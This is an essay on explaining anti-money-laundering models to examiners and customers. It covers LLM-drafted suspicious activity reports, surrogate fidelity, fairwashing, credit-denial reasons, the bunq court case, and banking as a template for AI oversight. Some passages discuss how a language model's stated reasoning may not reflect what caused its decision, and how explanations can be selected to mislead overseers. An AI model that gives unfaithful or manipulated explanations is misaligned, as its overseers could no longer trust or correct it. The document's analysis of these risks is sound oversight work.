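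There is less evidence about drafts of actual suspicious activity reports. In *Co-Investigator AI*, a 2025 system for drafting these reports, several agents gather the evidence, one writes the narrative and another checks it for coherence and compliance with the rules before an investigator reviews it. Experts rated the system's transaction analysis, but their ratings don't show how often a draft invents or omits something. An automatic check for coherence can't show this either, since a false narrative can be coherent.

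### Is the stated reason the real one?

*Co-Investigator AI* has its language model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and presents them as the model's reasoning. But the model generates this text too, and it may not describe what determined the conclusion. A bank can test a stated reason by removing the evidence for it. If an agent recommends a report because of the payments to Company B, the bank can delete those payments from a copy of the file and run the agent again. If the agent still recommends a report, the payments were not necessary to the recommendation.

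If a committee decides to file and then asks a language model for a narrative, the model has to justify a decision made without it. It will probably find something to write, because most busy accounts contain a few odd payments. If the analyst recorded her grounds before asking for a draft, the record would at least show which reasons came before the draft.

It may not matter much to the FIU whether a reason caused the decision. The dated deposits and transfers are just as useful if the committee noticed them only after it had decided. The law partly supports this view. "Reason to suspect" depends on what the facts support, whatever the analyst had in mind. Under the British statute, the information to disclose is either what the suspicion is actually based on or what gives reasonable grounds for it.

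The cause matters a great deal to the bank, because if its staff or its model pick out shops with foreign owners, every narrative could be accurate and still hide this. The bank would find the bias only if it looked at alerts on other shops with the same deposits and payments and saw that it had closed them.

Analysts may rationalise too, deciding within a minute that a customer is suspicious and spending the next hour finding reasons to put in the report. FFIEC accepts that narratives are subjective "by their nature". In the experiment by Weerts and colleagues, SHAP values changed the reasons some participants gave without noticeably improving their decisions. No published study seems to have measured how often the writers of suspicious activity reports rationalise, so nobody can say that language models do it more.

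The objection is a good reason to apply the same checks to narratives written by people, but not to drop them for language models. A supervisor can ask an analyst what she looked at and in what order, and although her memory may be unreliable, she reviewed the file herself. A language model can also write a fluent case for either decision in seconds. A bank could have its drafting model argue from the same file for reporting the shop and then for closing the alert. If both texts are convincing, good writing is not evidence that the decision was right. If one model drafts thousands of reports, its habits will appear in all of them, whereas habits differ between analysts.

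Software is in one respect easier to test than people, because a bank can run a model again with one fact removed as often as it likes. Committee members who have already discussed Company B can't forget it, so for the same test the bank would need to show a different group of investigators a copy of the file without those payments and see whether they still chose to report the shop.

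## Summarising the whole model for examiners

A good narrative explains the suspicion about one shop. An examiner also has to judge the detector that flagged the shop, and nobody can understand a thousand boosted trees by reading them. Banks can offer a summary instead, often a global surrogate. Unlike LIME's surrogates, this simpler model imitates the opaque one across all customers.

### Building a small model that imitates the detector

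The bank first scores a large group of customers with the detector and records which of them score high enough for an alert. It then trains a small decision tree or rule list to predict those alerts. The training uses the detector's output, not past SARs, so the aim is to reproduce the detector's alerts whether or not they are right. Finally, the bank applies both models to customers it had set aside and reports how often they agree. This is the usual measure of fidelity:

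fidelity = customers on whom the two models agree / all customers compared.

For a detector that flagged the corner shop, the surrogate might be this rule list:

1. Alert if cash deposits are more than twice those of similar businesses and most are round amounts.
2. Otherwise, alert if the account is less than a year old and most incoming money leaves within two days.
3. Otherwise, do not alert.

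An examiner can read this list in half a minute and see that the shop meets the first rule. A longer list would imitate the detector more closely but be harder to read. A tree with a separate branch for every alert would match the detector perfectly but would not summarise it, so a fidelity figure means little without the number of rules.

Software vendors sell surrogates for this purpose. SAS's white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anti-Money Laundering* lists them among the techniques that could help a bank justify its models to regulators, but concedes that a surrogate "will not completely emulate" the model.

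It is hard to tell whether examiners are satisfied with such summaries. The American model guidance of April 2026 mentions interpretability measures without defining them, and no public record seems to show an examiner accepting or rejecting a surrogate. American Banker's *When AI suspects money laundering, banks struggle to explain why* calls regulators' expectations "muddy". An executive at the consulting firm Genpact says in the article that views on AI differ between agencies and even between the individual regulators assigned to a bank. The article relies mostly on vendors and consultants, so it is weak evidence of what examiners think.

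### How 99.92% agreement can hide 400 alerts

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers and its detector alerts on 1,000 of them. The surrogate also alerts on 1,000, but only 600 are the same customers.

| | Surrogate alerts | Surrogate does not alert |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alerts | 600 | 400 |
| Detector does not alert | 400 | 998,600 |

The two models agree on 999,200 customers, so the bank can truthfully report a fidelity of 99.92%. Yet the surrogate does not explain 400 of the detector's alerts, or 40%. A surrogate that never alerted on anyone would agree with the detector on 999,000 customers, a fidelity of 99.9%, which is only 0.02 percentage points below the rule list's.

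Checking a random sample of customers doesn't help. An examiner who compared the two models on 300 random customers would find no disagreement nearly four times in five, whereas in a sample of 300 of the detector's alerts she would expect to find about 120 that the surrogate had missed.

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves a similar point about surrogates that stand in for costly experiments. Suppose a surrogate badly overrates one candidate in 1,000, and researchers always pick the highest-rated of 1,000 candidates. The error would look rare in a random audit, but the pick could still be overrated most of the time. The paper recommends that researchers "audit the workflow, not the distribution", which here means checking the cases the model selects.

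The rarity of alerts also causes trouble in training, because software that simply maximises agreement with the detector may return an empty list, as CORELS can when laundering is rare. One remedy is to train on a balanced sample, such as the 1,000 alerts and 1,000 other customers. A tree trained this way might be right about 90% of each group, but across the whole bank it would alert on about 100,800 customers, only 900 of whom the detector had flagged. The bank therefore has to measure the result on the real mix of customers.

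The unexplained alerts may also be the most valuable ones. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that surrogates can closely match a neural network's predictions while losing the accuracy that made the network better than simpler models. In several cases, the surrogate predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. His tests used models that predict quantities rather than raise alerts, but a bank should take the possibility seriously. If it bought the detector to find mule accounts that its scenarios missed, a summary based on a surrogate that reproduces only the cash alerts won't show examiners how the detector finds those accounts. To check how valuable the unexplained alerts are, the bank can count how many of the alerts that led to SARs are among the 600 and how many are among the 400.

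### The same alerts for different reasons

Even a surrogate that matched every alert could misdescribe the detector. Suppose the detector alerts on cash-heavy businesses with foreign owners, while the surrogate alerts on cash-heavy businesses that send money abroad every month. If all the foreign-owned businesses send money abroad every month and no others do, the two models agree on every customer. The examiner sees a reasonable rule about transfers and does not learn that the detector uses the owner's nationality.

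A surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a model without sharing any of its features. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with a simple case in which two features always have the same value, the model uses one, and the surrogate uses the other. A surrogate can also make it look as if a model uses a feature when it doesn't, as Rudin's COMPAS example shows.

More recent work has found the same gap in language models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether researchers can study open models to explain closed ones. It concludes that two models can make matching predictions, or even have similar internal mechanisms, while giving weight to different parts of the input. It recommends testing a surrogate on the kind of claim it will be used to support. A bank that wants to claim its detector relies on foreign transfers should test that claim directly.

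To do so, the bank can remove the transfers from copies of the flagged customers' data and score the copies again. In the example, the surrogate's alerts would disappear but the detector's would remain. The bank can test each rule in the summary this way, just as it can test individual reason codes.

### Surrogates designed to mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations could win people's trust. They used data on about 32,000 American defendants released on bail and first asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

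The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted. They wrote three high-fidelity explanations of it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
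| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Of the three explanations, the one with the highest fidelity produced the least trust, because it showed that the model used race and gender. With only about ten people in each group, the percentages are rough, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to dismiss. A warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent the effect. Six other students could ask for different views of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. That group is too small to show that questioning a model solves the problem, but an examiner who can ask for another view is better placed than one who receives a single page.

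Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the deception. They define fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values, such as treating groups fairly. Their software, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups in how often the rule list gives a positive prediction. A higher β makes the rule list look fairer but usually lowers its fidelity. The software produces many candidate rule lists, and a dishonest company can choose among them.

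The researchers tried this on random forests that predicted incomes and reoffending. For incomes, the forest's gap between men and women was 0.13. They found a rule list with a gap of 0.058 that still agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people. For reoffending, the forest's gap between racial groups was 0.17. The rule list's gap was 0.080, but it agreed with the forest on only 74.8% of people, which is low enough that an attentive examiner would ask questions.

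One defence is to test the surrogate on people whose data the company did not have when building it. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that this would miss most cases. Across several types of model, surrogates less than half as unfair as the original model had a fidelity above 90% on three datasets and above 81% on a fourth, and their fidelity was about the same on new people.

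They also compared the surrogates with models other than the ones being explained. In one test on the income data, a surrogate agreed with the neural network it was built to explain on 95% of people, and with three quite different models on 93% to 95%. Because the surrogate fits all four models almost equally well, it reveals little about how any one of them works.

An honest bank can still produce a misleading surrogate. If its developers train twenty trees of similar fidelity and show the one that best matches textbook descriptions of money laundering, they have made the same selection without any special software. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes how an organisation can exploit this freedom, for example by citing income to a rejected loan applicant when the decision depended on a demographic group. The bank can guard against this by fixing the size of the tree and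 the method for choosing one before it trains any. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest the stronger check of finding the full range of unfairness among surrogates with similar fidelity. If the range is wide, no single surrogate is good evidence that the model is fair.

### Can an examiner detect a misleading surrogate?

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposes a detector for fairwashing. For each group of people, it calculates how often the surrogate reproduces the model's positive predictions and how often it predicts a positive where the model does not. A surrogate that hasn't been manipulated should have similar error rates in every group, while a manipulated one needs different error rates to even out how often each group gets a positive prediction. In one test on the reoffending data, halving the surrogate's apparent unfairness roughly quadrupled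 the difference in errors between groups.

How well the method works depends on where the examiner sets the limit. With a loose limit, an informed cheat could make one unfair model look completely fair without being caught. With a stricter limit, the cheat could at most halve the apparent gap, from 0.214 to 0.107.

The researchers also prove that an imperfect surrogate normally understates an unfair model's gap even if it makes errors at the same rates in both groups. If T is the share of the model's alerts that the surrogate reproduces, and F is the share of other customers that it wrongly flags, then

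gap in surrogate = (T − F) × gap in model.

Suppose 100,000 of the bank's customers have foreign owners, and the detector alerts on 280 of them and on 720 of the other 900,000 customers. It flags the first group 3.5 times as often. The surrogate in the earlier example flags 60% of the customers the detector alerts on (T = 0.6) and about 0.04% of the rest (F ≈ 0.0004). With the same error rates in both groups, it would flag about 208 foreign-owned customers and 792 others, which is only 2.4 times as often. The summary would then understate the difference even though nobody had manipulated it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes cherry-picking as a problem that detection cannot completely eliminate.

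Unlike the outside auditors in these studies, bank examiners can ask for the detector's actual alerts. The bank can count alerts and false positives for each group directly, so it has no reason to estimate them from a surrogate. The Dutch Banking Association recommends both counts as possible fairness measures. They require data on group membership, which privacy law often restricts, though the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation allows banks to process sensitive data where necessary and with strict safeguards. Examiners can use a difference in alert rates to decide where to look for discrimination, but the difference alone does not prove it.

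### Measuring fidelity where the alerts are

A bank that still wants to use a surrogate should report what share of the detector's alerts the surrogate reproduces, and what share of the surrogate's alerts the detector also raised. In the example, both figures are 60%. A surrogate that never alerts scores zero on the first measure, even though it agrees with the detector on the 999,000 unflagged customers.

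The bank should also report fidelity near the alert threshold, where small differences determine whether an analyst reviews a customer. Suppose the bank tests the surrogate on the 500 lowest-scoring alerts and the 500 customers who came closest to an alert without getting one. If the surrogate misses 300 of the first group and wrongly flags 200 of the second, it is right about half of these 1,000 customers, which is no better than chance. The same surrogate could reproduce 400 of the 500 highest-scoring alerts. It would then describe the obvious cases fairly well but be useless for explaining why the bank set the threshold where it did.

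Overall figures can also hide kinds of customer or laundering risk that the surrogate barely covers. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured the fidelity of four explanation methods for different groups in data on incomes, law students, hospital patients and defendants. For disadvantaged groups, fidelity was up to 21% below average. Giving the groups more equal weight in training reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them.

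One of their measures is the distance between average fidelity and the fidelity for the worst-served group. A bank can apply it to overlap on alerts, here sorted by the risk that analysts recorded:

| Laundering risk | Detector's alerts | Also in the surrogate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring of cash | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Transfers to high-risk countries | 300 | 135 | 45% |
| Money mules | 200 | 15 | 7.5% |
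| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

The largest gap is 52.5 percentage points. This surrogate summarises well how the detector finds structuring but captures almost nothing about how it finds mules. The bank could present it as a summary of the structuring alerts only and build another for the mules, or admit that it has no readable account of the mule alerts. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) likewise recommends flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

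The bank can make the same table for customer segments, such as shops, charities and private individuals, but the figures for small segments are less reliable. With 20 alerts in a segment, an overlap of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

If a short rule list reaches an overlap of, say, 95% for every risk and segment, the bank should explain to the examiner why it doesn't replace the detector with the list, which anyone could read.

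### Counting alerts by laundering risk

A bank can also summarise what the detector finds without imitating it. The Dutch Banking Association suggests calculating the Shapley contributions for every alert, assigning each feature to a laundering risk, and adding up the contributions for each risk. Dividing each total by the alert threshold gives the approximate number of alerts for that risk.

For example, the corner shop scored 0.80 in the three-feature model, above the alert threshold of 0.70. The cash contributed 0.425 and the round amounts 0.250, and the bank assigns both to structuring. The new account contributed 0.075, which the bank assigns to the misuse of new accounts.

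| Risk | Contribution | Divided by 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring | 0.675 | 0.96 alerts |
| Misuse of new accounts | 0.075 | 0.11 alerts |
| Total | 0.750 | 1.07 alerts |

One alert is counted as 1.07 alerts because the contributions add up to the score minus the average customer's score, and this difference rarely equals the threshold. The error is harmless if the examiner knows the figures are approximate. The bank can remove it by dividing each contribution by the alert's own total instead, which gives structuring 0.90 of the alert and the new account 0.10.

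Yearly totals of these figures show which risks the detector's alerts mainly concern. The bank can repeat the calculation for alerts that led to SARs, or count the SARs for each risk if investigators recorded it. The association also proposes counting the features that relate to each risk. This is useful for rare kinds of laundering that produce few alerts, since a detector with no relevant features is unlikely to find them.

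If cash features are relevant to both structuring and front companies, the counts depend on which risk the bank assigns them to. Correlated features can also move alerts from one risk to another without any change in the detector. The association says that a high count suggests good coverage only if the features are soundly assigned, and that experts have to check the assignments.

A low count is harder to interpret. If the table shows two alerts a year for trade in falsely priced goods, few customers may be doing this, or the detector may be missing those who do. The association recommends comparing the bank's SARs for each risk and customer segment with public information about laundering threats, adjusted for the bank's own exposure. A bank that finances a lot of foreign trade would then have to explain why it had only two alerts.

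Shapley contributions explain little about the cases the detector missed, so they can't settle the matter. Suppose a launderer scores 0.06 when the average customer scores 0.05. His contributions must add up to 0.01, whereas those of any alert in the example add up to at least 0.65. He might have +0.03 for new payees and −0.02 for his long history with the bank, but neither figure shows that he was trading in falsely priced goods. If the detector has no feature for prices, none of his score can be attributed to them. Once analysts have assigned the missed cases to risks by hand, the association wants banks to check that no single risk accounts for a disproportionate share of them.

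### What an examiner could ask for

An examiner could ask for several kinds of evidence that a detector works, that the bank understands it and that it treats customers acceptably. Each kind supports a limited conclusion, and no single document can show all three. The following list is a proposal, not an official requirement.

| Request | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
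| The surrogate, its number of rules, and its overlap on alerts among customers not used to build it | The rules reproduce a known share of the alerts | Whether the detector uses the same features |
| Overlap near the threshold and for each segment and risk | The summary is not limited to obvious cases or common customers | Why the detector raised the alerts outside the overlap |
| A sample of alerts that the surrogate missed, with the analysts' findings | What kinds of alerts the summary leaves out | How the detector found them |
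| New scores after changing the features named in the rules | The detector depends on those features | Whether it also depends on others |
| Alerts and false positives for each customer group, counted from the detector itself | Whether groups receive alerts at different rates | Whether a difference is justified |
| Alerts and SARs by laundering risk | Which risks the detector finds | Which cases it misses |
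| Invented customers for each known typology, scored by the detector | It can recognise typical versions of those methods | Whether it recognises real or new versions |
| Below-the-line samples, with missed cases sorted by risk | A limit on how many cases the detector misses in the sampled range | Cases that reviewers did not recognise |
| Old alerts chosen by the examiner and scored again with the saved model and data | The bank's records are complete enough to reproduce its decisions | Whether the decisions were right |

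The examiner should choose some of the cases herself, because a bank that selects the missed alerts, invented customers or old scores can easily pick ones that make the detector look good, perhaps without meaning to. She should also ask for new results after a major retraining, since the old surrogate may describe a model that the bank no longer uses. American Banker reports that banks and regulators disagree about whether every change to a model requires new validation.

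A small bank that buys its detector may not be able to inspect the trees. Most of these requests require only inputs, scores and alerts, so the bank can still meet them if the vendor lets it score altered and invented customers. Reproducing old alerts also requires the vendor to keep earlier versions of the model, so the bank should write that obligation into the contract before it needs them.

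## Banks' duty to give reasons as a precedent for overseeing AI

An examiner can read the whole suspicious-activity file on the corner shop, but the bank may not even tell the shopkeeper that the file exists. If the same bank refuses him a loan, however, American law entitles him to reasons. Both rules are older than the models that banks now use, so they give some idea of what a duty to give reasons achieves when software makes many of the decisions.

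*Explainability in AI Policies*, a review of policy documents, finds that they often rely on coarse notions of explanation. It suggests that policymakers want explanations mainly as a risk-management tool for AI oversight, and that there is no agreement on what makes an explanation valid.

### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an American lender that refuses an applicant credit must notify them, generally within 30 days. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them.

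*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade body America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that a lender gives an insufficient reason if it tells an applicant only that he failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. But a sufficient reason can be very short. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that he hadn't lived at his address long enough.

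In its official interpretation of the rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. This makes faithfulness a legal requirement, which the American guidance on detection models does not do.

Even so, the lender's choice of method can change the reasons it gives. With a scoring system, it may name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose the shopkeeper needs 78 points and gets 50.

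| Factor | His points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Compared with all applicants, he is 15 points short on income and 20 short on residence, so residence is the main reason. Compared with those who just passed, he is 20 short on income and 10 short on residence, so income becomes the main reason. The lender would probably list both factors if there were only two, but with forty, the choice of comparison group could determine which four appear in the notice, just as the baseline can change an analyst's reason codes.

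If the lender used a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives the applicant further information and rights. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) lists these as the credit score, the range of possible scores, up to four key factors in the score, and the right to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it. An applicant who finds someone else's unpaid debt in his file can dispute it and apply again. Neither law requires the lender to reconsider its decision, or to prove to him that its model should take into account how long he has lived at an address.

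### Two circulars that are no longer in force

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. In the first, the agency said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its refusals. It also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation.

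The second circular dealt with sample forms. Regulation B includes a form with a checklist of common reasons, and a lender that uses it properly satisfies the duty to give reasons. This provision is still in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, last checked for updates in August 2026. Suppose a lender uses a model and refuses an applicant mainly because of where he shops, then ticks "insufficient income" as the closest reason on the list. The CFPB's position was that the lender could not rely on the checklist in such a case, because the ticked reason was not the real one.

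CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day, a step that SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes as not necessarily final. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau did not dispute the documents' content or conclusions. The bureau's stated policy, quoted in Mondaq's *CFPB Rescinds 67 Guidance Documents*, is to reissue guidance only if it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. Some compliance advice, such as RiskTemplate's *AI Explainability* (2026), still presents the 2022 circular as a current requirement.

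Despite the withdrawal, Regulation B and its official interpretation still require lenders to give specific reasons that describe what they scored, with no exception for complicated models. But the bureau no longer says explicitly that a lender who can't meet this requirement must not use the model, and it has dropped its warning about unvalidated explanations.

### A bunq customer asks why

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, lets people see the personal data a company holds about them and, in some cases, learn the logic behind an automated decision. A customer of bunq, a Dutch app-based bank, tried to use these rights to find out why the bank had investigated him. He is Brenno de Winter, a cybersecurity expert and privacy activist, according to the Dutch IT news site Computable.

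In November 2023 bunq asked him to show where his income came from, and blocked his accounts. Vixio's *Dutch Court Dismisses GDPR Request, Emphasising Precedence Of AML Laws* (2024) reports that he had missed the deadline for sending the documents. A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case*, a more detailed account by a law firm, reports that bunq blocked the accounts before the deadline, and Computable also describes the block as premature. bunq lifted the block on the day he sent the documents.

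De Winter then asked what had prompted the investigation and how the monitoring system worked. bunq told him that the system had flagged a payment and disclosed much of his data, including his nationality, number of payments and risk score, but refused to say more. On 9 September 2024, the Hague District Court upheld the refusal.

The court first held that there had been no automated decision. An algorithm had flagged the payment without human involvement, but a flag has no consequences unless somebody acts on it, and a bunq employee had decided to open an investigation. "That was not a decision by the system itself," the judge wrote, in translation. Employees had also requested and assessed the documents, blocked the accounts and unblocked them. bunq therefore did not have to disclose the system's logic.

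The court refused De Winter's request for the reasons behind bunq's investigation, even though no automated decision was involved. Dutch law lets a company restrict access to data to prevent crime, and bunq had argued that knowing how its system worked would help criminals get around it. The court found that the bank's interest in meeting its anti-money-laundering duties outweighed De Winter's interest in knowing why it had investigated him. It added that he had some explanation, because he knew that a payment was the cause and could look at all his payments.

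The court ordered him to pay bunq's costs of €2,062. He has announced an appeal and points to bunq's 2022 case against the Dutch central bank, which revealed that bunq used AI in its customer checks.

On the first point, the court gave much more weight to the presence of an employee than to what she contributed. An employee who opened an investigation after every flag would presumably meet the same test. To learn how much employees contribute, a court could ask how often the bank's staff look at a flag and decide to do nothing.

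De Winter also received a less specific explanation than a refused borrower would. "Length of residence" names the fact that counted against the applicant, but a payment has an amount, a date, a sender and a country, any of which might have set off the system.

Customers can sometimes challenge a bank's decision even when the bank keeps its reasons secret. The Dutch bank bunq ended its relationship with a customer and kept the balance because it suspected laundering of fraud proceeds. Kifid (2024), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, found that bunq should pay the money out.

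Kifid's *Uitspraak 2025 0043* (2025) concerns an account that bunq closed after about five weeks, citing "unusual activities and discrepancies" compared with normal banking behaviour. Kifid accepted that bunq's legal duty of secrecy excused it from explaining its investigation, but held the closure invalid. Both rulings were non-binding, so they offer only weak protection, but they show that a complaints body can judge a bank's action without giving the customer the reasons behind the suspicion.

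### What the two duties achieve

A borrower who is told why he was refused may be able to correct an error in his address history, or pay off a debt and reapply. A customer whom the bank has reported cannot respond at all. This affects accuracy as well as fairness, because the customer can often explain the transactions. De Winter's documents got his accounts unblocked within a day. An American bank may ask the shopkeeper about his cash, but he has to answer without knowing what it suspects.

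Suspicious activity reports are easier to audit than the reasons lenders give for denying credit. The police can ask for the deposit slips behind a report's narrative and check every amount. A borrower who is denied credit gets a one-line notice and has no access to the model, so only the lender and its supervisor can compare the stated reasons with the score. If the lender ticked the closest reason on the form instead of giving the actual one, it may have broken the law, but the borrower is unlikely to find out.

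It is unclear whether either duty leads to better decisions. A lender might drop a factor it would be embarrassed to print in a notice, and an analyst who has to write down her grounds might look at the account again. The experiments on fraud analysts found little benefit from explanations, but those analysts were reading reasons rather than giving their own, so the results don't settle the question.

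Both duties can also become formalities. Lenders can pick an acceptable phrase from the checklist, and a bank can write that a customer "is structuring" without giving any facts. An investigator can send a useless report back with questions, but a borrower who is told "length of residence" has received all that the rule requires.

### Accepting a model that nobody can fully explain

In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) consider what supervisors should do when a model performs well but no one can explain it adequately. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, published the paper, though the views are the writers' own. The paper covers financial firms' models in general and does not focus on money laundering.

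The paper points out that, under existing guidance, explanations matter most for the models that are hardest to explain, because supervisors expect more of riskier models and a model that is hard to explain usually gets a higher risk rating. Bought-in models add to the difficulty. In a British survey, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires a firm to treat such a model as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Japan's supervisor accepts that validation may have to rely on the best information available.

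Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that firms start with models that people can understand, or else combine several explanation methods. Developers who want a more complex model would have to show how much better it performs. If its explanations still fall short of the supervisor's standard, the supervisor could grant a waiver, provided the shortfall is limited and the model is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use is, and the firm would have to adopt extra safeguards.

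The table below matches these safeguards to the functions that a reason serves, which the paper does not do, and adds what each safeguard would miss.

| What a reason makes possible | Safeguard that could replace it | What the safeguard misses |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst notices a mistake in one case | Human oversight, if she investigates the case herself | Cases that never reach her |
| A validator checks that the model behaves sensibly | Frequent tests of whether outputs are stable and repeatable, some of them by third parties | A model that is consistently wrong |
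| Managers notice that the model no longer suits the customers | Continuous monitoring of outputs | Errors that don't change the pattern of outputs |
| The firm realises that it should stop using the model | Automatic circuit breakers, and readiness to withdraw the model quickly | Failures that nobody sees |
| The customer contests the decision | None of the listed safeguards | Whatever the customer knows and the firm doesn't |

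Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend that model guidance also cover simple explanations for customers and channels for complaints. They note that a counterfactual, such as how much lower an applicant's debt had to be for a mortgage to be approved, may suit consumers better than a technical account. A bank can give a borrower this kind of explanation but cannot give one to a suspected money launderer.

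A waiver would be much harder to justify for a laundering detector than for a credit model. Laundering detection has no outcome as clear as a default, so a bank could seldom show that its detector was unambiguously better. Circuit breakers are also less useful. Software can halt a trading model after heavy losses, but when a detector misses a launderer, there is no visible loss or complaint to trigger a halt.

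The paper suggests allowing complex AI in models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold only for certain kinds of exposure, or setting a floor under the result. A bank that keeps a few scenarios running alongside its detector has something similar to a floor, because certain cash deposits will raise an alert however low the model scores the customer.

### The case for borrowing from banks

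No published work seems to argue at length that suspicious activity reporting is a good model for overseeing AI, but several practices that writers on AI recommend are familiar in banks. *Explainability in AI Policies* recommends how to allocate accountability to those who provide explanations. The Dutch Banking Association says that analysts in Dutch banks, rather than automated systems, currently decide whether to report a customer. Someone can therefore ask the analyst what she looked at. The bunq ruling depended on an employee having made a similar choice.

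Banks also record the grounds for a report when they make the decision. A later reader can use the supporting documents to check those grounds against the facts, which is more reliable than asking people to recall their reasoning. Independent validators can look for faults that a model's developers would rather not find. For models with a waiver, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want third parties to run some of the tests.

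Inspection on demand seems the most valuable of these practices because it depends least on explanations. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Bunq fined €2.6m in the Netherlands for monitoring breaches* reports that the Dutch central bank needed to inspect only the four customer files behind bunq's 2025 fine. The central bank could fault how bunq had followed up its alerts without knowing why the software had raised them.

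Inspection also makes it easier to defend withholding information from customers. De Winter could not see how bunq's system worked, but the supervisor could examine the bank. If no supervisor had access and used it, a bank that kept part of its work secret on the grounds that disclosure would help criminals would be accountable to no one for that part.

### The case against, and where the comparison fails

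Banks tailor the reasons they give to the people who read them. Lenders learn which phrases satisfy the rule, and compliance staff learn what a good narrative sounds like. An AI developer required to file explanations would presumably also learn what its readers accept, and a language model can produce any number of explanations.

Banking offers little help in testing whether such reasons are the real ones. Credit law requires the reasons to be accurate, but applicants can't check them, and the US model guidance of April 2026 sets no test for detection models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that policymakers too often overlook whether an explanation comes from an interpretable model or from a post-hoc method. An AI regulator that copied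 banks' reason codes without asking how the explanations were produced would have the same difficulty testing them.

The problem is worse for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this text may resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. They contrast it with 2025 research that examines the computation itself, tracing some of the intermediate steps inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a regulator required AI systems to file a written reason for each important action, it would collect a lot of readable text without knowing how much of it was true.

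Overseeing AI may also involve the same secrecy and the same lack of feedback, which keeps a bank from learning which of its reasons were good. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singapore's financial regulator on a similar difficulty with generative AI, which firms use for tasks where a known right answer to test against may be hard to find.

The comparison between banks and AI systems fails most clearly because their overseers need reasons for different purposes. A bank's report on a corner shop is about the shopkeeper's conduct, so the police can use its facts whether or not they caused the bank's decision to report. Someone overseeing an AI system often wants to predict what it will do next, so she needs to know what caused its last decision. A reason that was true and relevant but played no part in that decision would mislead her.

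Banks also usually have a person between the model's output and any consequence for the customer. The Hague court relied on this, and its argument would not cover software that blocked accounts by itself. An overseer also cannot always reconstruct what happened by running the system again. A set of boosted trees gives the same score for the same saved data, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a language model's output can vary even when its input does not. A firm using another company's language model may also never find out how that company trained it, so the employee it names as responsible could be unable to answer the most important questions.

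A regulator that still wanted to follow banking's example would have to choose whether to put the duty to give reasons in law or in guidance. The CFPB's 2022 circular on complex algorithms lasted about three years, while the older duty in Regulation B to give specific reasons is still in force.
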